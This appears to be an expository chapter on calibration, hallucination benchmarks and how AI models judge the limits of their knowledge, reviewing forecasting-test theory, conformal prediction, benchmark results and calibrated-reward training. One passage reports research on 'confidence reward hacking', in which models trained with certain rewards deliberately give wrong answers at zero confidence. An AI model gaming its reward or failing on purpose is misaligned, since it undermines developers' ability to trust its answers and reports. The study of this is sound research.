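Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend the Brier score for identifying experts because it also reflects how well a forecaster separates days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely. This recommendation does not contradict Shmaya's theorem, because the Brier score cannot serve as a test that true experts always pass. If the chance of rain is 50% every day, a forecaster who knows this will still score about 0.25 and fail a test that requires 0.20 or lower. The score is better for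 comparing forecasters on the same days.

Another solution is to ask for more than daily forecasts. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, have the forecaster announce a whole theory before any data arrive, giving the chance of rain after every possible history. No matter how an ignorant forecaster randomises among theories, the forecaster is certain to fail their test on some sequences. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, construct such a test explicitly without that assumption.

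Pomatto explains the idea with swans in *Calibration and Approachability*. For each theory, the tester finds a number *n* such that the theory gives less than a 5% chance that the first *n* swans are all white and a black one turns up later. The tester rejects the theory if exactly this happens. A forecaster with the true theory then fails less than 5% of the time.

If the theory is that each swan is white with probability 0.5, independently of the others, *n* is 5. If the probability is 0.99, *n* is 299. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between these two theories is certain to fail if 299 white swans are followed by a black one, because that sequence refutes both. If more theories are added, some longer run of white swans followed by a black one will refute them all.

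The tester could not do this with daily forecasts. To find *n*, the tester must know what the theory predicts after 1,000 white swans, or 10,000, but once a black swan has appeared, the forecaster never has to make those predictions. A language model with fixed internal numbers is easier to test this way than a weather forecaster, because researchers can give it any history and read off its predictions.

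Olszewski and Sandroni describe how a tester might base a contract on such a test. For example, a forecaster might get 1 for submitting a theory and lose 2 if the test rejects it. Someone who knows the true theory fails at most 5% of the time, so they can expect to gain at least 0.90. An ignorant forecaster who plans for the worst case expects to lose 1, so they don't submit a theory.

A less pessimistic ignorant forecaster might sign anyway and do well. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that their test is likely to catch an ignorant forecaster, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. In the swan example, the sequences that expose the cheat may rarely occur. These tests show that gaming is not always possible, but they are not a practical way to find out what a forecaster knows.

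### Calibration within groups

Developers usually worry more about errors that an average conceals than about a cunning forecaster. The model from earlier gets 95% of questions about famous people right and 40% of those about obscure people. If it gets equal numbers of each and reports 67.5% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is far too low for questions about Marie Curie and far too high for those about the forgotten botanist.

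*Multicalibration* rules this out by requiring calibration within every group on a list as well as overall. The groups can overlap, such as questions about scientists and questions about obscure people. For every group *g* on the list and every confidence *p*, the condition is

|Pr(*Y* = 1 | *f* = *p*, case in *g*) − *p*| ≤ *α*,

where *α* is a small tolerance. In practice it applies only where *g* contains enough cases with confidence *p* to measure the frequency.

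One way to do this is to search for a group and a confidence level where the gap is too large, change those confidences to the observed frequency, and search again. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the square of the gap times the share of cases it affects. In the example, the first correction raises the confidence for famous people from 67.5% to 95%, and the second lowers it for obscure people to 40%. Each lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.275² ≈ 0.038, so together they reduce it from 0.219 to 0.144. The score cannot go below zero, so the search must end if every correction has to exceed some minimum size.

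This gives the model resolution as well as calibration, at least where the listed groups differ. It also partly avoids the generality problem, because the model's confidence matches its success rate both for people in general and for obscure people. But someone has to write the list, and calibration isn't guaranteed for groups left off it. If the model is much worse on obscure botanists than on other obscure people, it will remain overconfident about them unless botanists are on the list.

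The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same population as the cases used to make the corrections, but it can still hold under some kinds of distribution shift. If the share of questions about famous people rises from half to nine in ten, a uniform confidence of 67.5% becomes much too low, because the model now gets 89.5% right. The corrected figures of 95% for famous people and 40% for others still hold, because only the mix of groups has changed.

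But the guarantee fails if the success rate within a group changes. A sailor might calibrate the red-sky saying separately for summer and winter in the North Atlantic, but both figures would be wrong in the tropics. Grouping by latitude as well would help only if the sailor already had records from the tropics.

Foster and Vohra's lesson applies to multicalibration too. Olszewski and Sandroni note that an ignorant forecaster can also pass tests that check calibration on many separate parts of a sequence.

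### Sets that contain the right answer

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers instead of attaching a probability to each answer. The set is designed to contain the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose the developers of the bird-naming network have 99 photographs that they did not use in training and whose species they know. For each photograph, the network assigns a probability to each species.

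1. For each photograph, they compute a score that is high when the network did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true species.
2. They put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with *n* photographs and a permitted error rate *α*, they take the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
3. For a new photograph, they list every species whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the list contains every species to which the network gives at least 15%.

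A clear photograph may produce a list with only "robin" on it, while a blurred one may produce three kinds of gull.

The promise holds if the new photograph is *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. The score of its true species is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true species is on the list. This doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is.

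That generality is also a weakness. A program that lists every bird species nine times out of ten and none the other time will include the right bird exactly 90% of the time, yet it knows as little about birds as A does about the weather. With conformal prediction, the evidence of knowledge is how short the lists are.

The 90% is also an average over all cases. Suppose 80% of photographs are easy and their lists always contain the right species, while the other 20% are hard and their lists contain it only half the time. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. If users start sending more pictures taken at dusk and the hard share rises to 60%, the average drops to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. The new photographs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies, even though the network is the same.

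Developers can set a separate threshold for each kind of photograph if they can recognise the kinds and have enough examples of each. They can also keep adjusting the threshold if they keep finding out the right answers. Either way, they have to notice the shift or keep collecting answers, because they can't tell from the original 99 photographs how the system will perform at dusk.

### Does a knower have to be calibrated?

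Calibration is not sufficient for knowledge. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart give an example in which it rains every other day without fail. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated but has missed the pattern. The hedging forecaster is also calibrated, and knows at most that its forecasts will turn out to be calibrated.

Calibration does not seem to be necessary either. The bird network that outputs only a name has no confidence to calibrate, but by Goldman's standard it can know what bird is in the picture. Even for systems that report a confidence, a small mismatch between confidence and accuracy hardly matters. Suppose it rains every other day, and someone who has noticed the pattern puts the chance of rain at 95% before each wet day and 5% before each dry one. She is miscalibrated by five percentage points, but it would be very strange to deny for that reason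 that she knows it will rain tomorrow. If knowledge required exact calibration, people would know very little. Someone who is slightly overconfident, certain of 100 facts but right about 97, presumably still knows most of the 97.

A larger mismatch can matter, because the forecaster may doubt the answer too much to know it. Foster and Hart also consider a forecaster who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one. This forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, so the whole Brier score of 0.0625 is calibration error. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of a dry day arguably does not believe that it will rain, and so cannot know it. Carter's objection to Sosa's eye test also applies here, since low confidence gives people a reason to distrust good answers. But the obstacle to knowledge is the doubt, since a forecaster who said 75% and was right 75% of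 the time would be perfectly calibrated and no closer to knowing that it will rain.

Calibration is more plausibly part of grasping one's bounds. Tang's condition for justified confidence amounts to calibration within a narrow group of beliefs, those held on the same ground. But people other than the forecaster can supply the calibration. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were not calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecasts suggested. When the company switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra. *Calibeating* describes a simple way to automate such corrections, by replacing each forecast with the frequency at which the event has occurred after that same forecast so far. For any sequence of outcomes, this lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the original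 forecasts' calibration error.

A system that acts on its own confidence, with no one to correct it, does need to be roughly calibrated near the point where its decision changes. Suppose a right answer about tomorrow's weather earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and abstaining scores zero. Answering is then worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Over the original 100 days, B always abstains and scores zero, while C always answers and loses 100 points. With rain every other day, the forecaster who says 75% and 25% also always abstains, and misses out on 100 points. Anyone with the records of C and this last forecaster could correct both, but the same kind of correction would not help A, who says the same thing every day.

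## How well do AI systems tell what they know from what they do not?

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the company Artificial Analysis, also rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives no points for abstaining. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident. The test is meant to measure a model's knowledge together with its *second-order competence*, the ability to judge when it will be right.

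### When models decline to answer

In the original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search tools, with instructions to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

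If a model gives *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers and does not attempt *a* questions, out of *N* in all, its three scores are

- accuracy, which is *c*/*N*,
- the hallucination rate, which is *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), and
- the net score, which is 100(*c* − *i*)/*N*.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, not the share of its answers that are false.

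Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The gap between those two figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Wrong answers therefore made up about 57% of the 21% of questions it did not get right, but only about 13% of the answers it gave. The table compares it with three models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong and declined answers, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, are approximate and are calculated from the published scores.

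| Model (reasoning setting) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard, but only at its medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, which lets it reason more before answering, the rate is 11%, so a model's rate can change with its settings.

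Fable could have a high hallucination rate and still have a good grasp of its bounds. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is certain of 70 answers and right about all of them, 60% confident in another 20 and right about 12, and has no confidence in any answer to the last 10. It is perfectly calibrated. Under this scoring, its best policy is to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, which gives it 82 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for a net score of 74 and a hallucination rate of 8/18, or 44%. If it answers only when certain, its net score is 70 and its hallucination rate is zero, although its grasp of its bounds is the same in both cases.

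Argon's low rate is also ambiguous, because nobody knows how it would have done on the half of the questions it did not answer fully. If it would have got 10% of those right by guessing, then out of every 100 questions it withheld 5 of the 53 right answers it could have given and 45 of the 47 wrong ones, which would be excellent judgement. If it would have got 50% right, it withheld 25 of 73 right answers and 25 of 27 wrong ones, which looks more like general caution. To find out, researchers would have to make the model guess after it declines.

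A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. The third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can't have stored many obscure facts. If it gets 5% of the questions right, a rate of 8% means it answers just under 8% wrongly and leaves about 87% unanswered or only partly answered. It would then give more wrong answers than right ones. The lowest rate on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, 1%, belonged to another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

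The ranking by net score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were nine points, Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 points per 100 questions, and Argon would score 48 − 9 × 2 = 30. Argon overtakes Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer is a little over three times the reward for a right one. Fable might decline more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty, but the published scores do not show how well it would choose which answers to withhold.

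Models have improved much on this test within a year, mostly by answering more questions correctly. When Jackson and colleagues first ran it, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, mainly through higher accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable 5.2 scores far higher than both, but its hallucination rate is, if anything, higher than that of Claude 4.1 Opus. This comparison is a bit unfair to Fable, since the questions it still misses may be the most misleading ones.

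Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on the older questions Google's Argon was less accurate than the company's previous large model, at 50% against 55%. Argon still scored nearly as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was right 63% of the time, because Argon's hallucination rate was 15% and Astra's was 51%. On version 1.1 of the questions, Argon's rate fell to 4%, while Astra's stayed at about 50%. A hallucination rate measured on one set of questions may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

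### Questions a model should not be able to answer

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, use 3,000 questions that leave less doubt about what a model could have answered. The questions concern invented people and things, events after the model's training, extremely obscure facts, and details missing from a document the model has just received. For nearly all of them, the model should abstain or at least hedge.

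Across the 14 models in the main analysis, a combined score for declining to answer, avoiding outright falsehoods and reporting sensible confidence ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Almost all the models were near-perfect at finding details that a document did contain, so poor reading does not explain the differences in score. Models that declined more often were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer, although 14 models are too few to settle this. The result is plausible because a basketball player could learn to pass up long shots without getting better at estimating her chances on the shots she takes.

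The test penalizes guessing, which an ordinary quiz does not, but it doesn't penalize unnecessary refusals, so a model that declined every question would get full marks for holding back. Şenol and colleagues also excluded responses that used a separate reasoning stage, so their scores describe models answering straight away.

### Too sure on hard tests, not sure enough on easy ones

A stated confidence gives more information than abstention, which gives one bit per question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

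That average hides both overconfidence and underconfidence. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 36% of a set of logic puzzles from law school admission tests, with 86% confidence. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, it got 93% right with 79% confidence. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 97% of the same logic puzzles with 82% confidence.

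Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the questions. It gives a model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks how old the person will be at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability for each guess, so the researchers do not need to observe actual deaths or group answers into bins.

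| Margin allowed | Average confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

As the task gets easier between the two margins, the actual probability rises by 82 percentage points, but the models' confidence rises by only 46. The models are therefore overconfident when the task is harder and underconfident when it is easier.

Psychologists have known this *hard–easy effect* in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy sign of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. People's overconfidence could also come from motives such as a wish to feel competent. Finding the same pattern in language models makes the first explanation more plausible, though models learn from human writing and may have picked up human habits of stating confidence. They do share the human habit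 of rounding. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidence figures from models without a reasoning stage were multiples of five, as were 61% of those from reasoning models.

The effect also means that the nine-point overconfidence figure depends partly on the choice of tests. With more science trivia and fewer logic puzzles, the same models could have shown no overconfidence on average. Much the same caution applies to *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), which tested five models on 10,000 reasoning problems. Their accuracy varied considerably, but their confidence mostly stayed above 90%.

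Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models, and their expected calibration error was 0.037 instead of 0.150. Some of them may have relied partly on memorized life tables. Another model, used as a judge, detected strong signs of knowledge of the tables in 71% of the answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3. But it detected them in only 0.1% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that model's calibration error was still just 0.040. The hard–easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only answers with no such signs.

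This is good evidence of some second-order competence, at least on a task where the wording of the question shows how hard it is. Guessing a date of death to within a year is obviously harder than guessing it to within twenty. But a question about a forgotten botanist has the same form as one about Marie Curie, so a model has to detect the difference in some other way.

### Betting on the future

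Models may have seen the answers to an ordinary quiz in training. To avoid this, Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built KalshiBench from questions on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on real events. Nel gave five leading models of the time 300 of these questions, which covered sport, politics, companies and other topics. All had resolved after the models' training data ended, and the right answer to 60% of them was "no".

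Nel reports expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. But the prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that answers "no" should give a figure below 50%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a figure below 50% once. It had almost certainly reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated a confident and correct "no" as a confident and wrong "yes".

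| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence in its answer | Wrong when over 90% confident | Answers of "no" | Figures below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% | 191 | 177 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% | 211 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% | 228 | 117 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% | 231 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% | 204 | 42 |

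The last two columns nearly match for Claude, which had followed the instruction, and following it may account for much of Claude's lead in calibration. The average confidence in the table counts a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no", so the mix-up should not affect it much. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points and Claude by four to five. All five models were overconfident, and when they were more than 90% sure, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. The questions were hard, so we would expect overconfidence from the hard–easy effect.

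Claude was also only slightly more confident in its correct forecasts than in its wrong ones. Its confidence averaged 71% on the questions it got wrong, which implies about 75% on those it got right. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since even an ideal forecaster cannot tell which of ten close football matches will go against the odds.

Nel compares the models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. He puts their Brier scores at 0.15 to 0.20 and their calibration errors at roughly 0.03 to 0.05. Claude's Brier score was 0.227, barely better than the 0.24 that a forecaster would get by giving every question a 40% chance of "yes". But the superforecasters answered different questions, and Brier scores depend on how predictable the events are. The comparison therefore suggests that these models lagged behind the best human forecasters in late 2025,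 but it doesn't show by how much. Superforecasters are also a high standard, since ordinary people's calibration is notoriously poor, according to Michael and colleagues.

### When confidence follows the prompt

A confidence figure may be almost unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) gave a small 2024 model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the hospital records of 300 patients and asked whether each had developed acute kidney injury. They tried four prompts, some with four solved examples and some with hints about which details mattered most. The hints came from a conventional prediction program that was right 82% of the time.

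| Prompt | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 49.0% | 0.86 |
| Record and hints | 52.0% | 0.86 |
| Record and examples | 68.3% | 0.94 |
| Record, examples and hints | 75.3% | 0.94 |

Given only the patient's record, the model correctly identified no cases of kidney injury but was 86% confident. Adding examples to the prompt raised its confidence. Adding hints to those examples improved its accuracy by seven points but did not change its confidence. Its confidence also hardly varied between patients. With examples in the prompt, the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.533, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

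Dasula and colleagues got better results with a separate monitor, trained to predict whether the model was right from both systems' confidence and how far the model's stated reasons differed from the conventional program's. It raised the ranking measure to 0.71 and cut the calibration error from 0.254 to 0.080. A simpler monitor had an even lower calibration error, 0.043, but a ranking measure of only 0.551. It had learned the overall success rate but very little about individual cases, like the forecaster who says 50% every day.

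We can't judge current systems from one small model on one medical task. Meyer and colleagues' models gave far more informative confidence figures on trivia questions. Still, a user who saw only Qwen's "94% confident" could not tell whether that figure was informative.

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took answers from six open models and measured the models' confidence in each, presenting the answer either as the model's own or as the user's. Across three sets of questions and three ways of measuring confidence, models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own.

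Attributing an answer to the user instead of the model does not change how likely it is to be true, so at least one of the model's two confidence figures must be wrong. In these experiments the lower figure was usually nearer the truth, although discounting what users say could be sensible in general, since users make mistakes. Presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration by up to 26%, with no further training.

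The same effect may have influenced one of Michael and colleagues' tests. They showed models 1,790 answers, of which 52% were right, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The prompt told the model that the answers were its own, though other people had prepared them. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96% and o3's averaged 54%. Claude might have looked like a much better judge if the prompt had attributed the same answers to a stranger.

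## Why do language models guess, and do they register doubt internally?

One theory is that this overconfidence comes from how developers train and test language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season. The researchers argue that a model would make such errors even if its training text contained no mistakes, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards it for continuing to guess.

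### Why predicting text produces errors

The argument is that a model which wrote only valid statements would in effect be able to tell them from errors. If telling them apart is hard, the model will sometimes write errors.

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| members. All the training text is valid. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in *E*.
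2. Set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as the training source produces them, and half are errors picked at random from *E*.
3. Use the model as the judge, counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The share of items it misjudges is errᵢᵢᵥ.
4. It follows that err ≥ 2 errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here the calibration error *δ* is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and how often the training source produces those texts. It is a much weaker check than expected calibration error because it uses only one threshold.

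The judge can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. If it accepts an error, the model produces that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice the 1/(2|*E*|) probability that the test shows it. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model must still put the right total probability on the texts below the threshold. The valid ones can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

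Suppose the training text never gives the forgotten botanist's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true date, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

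The model could avoid the error by saying "I don't know". But if the training source always gives a date, a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" has a *δ* of 1, and the bound permits an error rate of zero. The first stage of training pushes the model away from this solution because, as Kalai and colleagues show, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the −log *p* penalty whenever *δ* is above zero.

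How often this happens depends on how many birthdays the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised a method that estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday it mentions only once. Removing any one of those statements would leave that person's birthday out of the data, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays are missing from the data. The facts seen once indicate how many facts are missing, but do not themselves cause the errors.

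For answers that follow no pattern, the resulting bound holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *N* is the number of training statements, *sr* is the share of them about a fact seen once, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million birthday statements, *sr* at 20% and *δ* at zero, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the model gets at least 18% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to just over 20% in this case, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

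The bound applies only to a model that has completed just the first stage of training, and it assumes that users' questions resemble the training text. It also doesn't explain every hallucination. For example, models have often invented references to articles, even though people mention most articles many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that neural networks may be worse than a database at storing such information.

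The theory does not make hallucination inevitable either, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, because a model can abstain. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, but it would predict poorly what people write.

A calibrated base model registers doubt about the botanist's birthday in one sense, because its probabilities are spread over the whole year. But the software picks one date and writes it in the same words it would use for Einstein's birthday, so the reader can't see that the probabilities were spread over other dates too.

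### Why guessing survives later training

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer gets one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get none, guessing is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, show the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored higher. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

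Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, and stating this in the question. A model with confidence *q* then expects to score

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *q* is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2.

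| Confidence | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Lose 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Lose 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Lose 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Tests have long penalised wrong answers, and AA-Omniscience already deducts one point for each, but stating the penalty to the model is new. A model given the penalty can adjust how cautiously it answers, so the same model can be the best at every threshold. An unstated penalty favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the scorer wanted.

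In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a stated penalty for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 under a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. A developer who cares about accuracy rankings would leave the safeguard out. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

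This is good evidence about what the tests reward, but it doesn't show how much the tests contribute to models' guessing. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation. People online who don't know an answer usually don't reply, so training text contains few examples of anyone saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding such examples would solve most of the problem, since their bound holds even for training text with many abstentions.

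### Rewarding honest confidence

Later training can also damage a model's calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early example. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, but less closely afterwards.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward to prevent this. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. It earns one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on its confidence, so the total is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating *q* = *p*, which yields *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the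 answer most likely to be right.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table's ranking measure is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking measure | Calibration error on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
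| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Under the usual reward, the model's confidence gave no information about which answers were right. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. But much of what the model learned was its overall success rate. Its Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 a forecaster would have scored by saying 62.1% every time. On unfamiliar tasks, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. A separate monitor trained on the answers of the model with the usual reward did nearly as well, with a calibration error of 7 percentage points on the original task and 24 on the others.

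The exact form of the reward matters because some forms encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, a model whose best answer is 60% likely to be right expects to lose 0.24 points, but it loses nothing if it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and find that it can happen in training on practical datasets. Adding a point for being right does not always prevent it. With that point and a logarithmic penalty, a model still scores better on average by deliberately failing when its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

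Tan and colleagues also prove that Kalai's penalties lead to rewards that are safe from this. Suppose the model states a confidence of *q*, and the trainers average its score over every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, counting the answer only when *q* is above *t*. They multiply each score by 1 − *t* to keep the penalties finite, so a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. Doubling the average gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the reward Damani and colleagues used. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward in this way.

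Training with a fixed penalty teaches the model one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes training models to follow whatever confidence target a user sets and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

### Looking for doubt inside the model

A model that states too much confidence may still register doubt internally. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues made the best-known early case for this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They prompted models to evaluate their own answers, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes these evaluations as partly calibrated.

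Armstrong and colleagues gave five small models 50 questions, each with a right answer and several wrong ones, and averaged the difference between the models' internal states for right and wrong answers. They used the resulting direction to score new answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the highest-scoring answer was right 72% to 81% of the time, while the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was right only 29% to 40% of the time.

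The signal was weaker when Armstrong and colleagues used it to judge single answers. It scored a right answer above a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 58% for the model's own probabilities. The paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that they have since become more doubtful about the claim.

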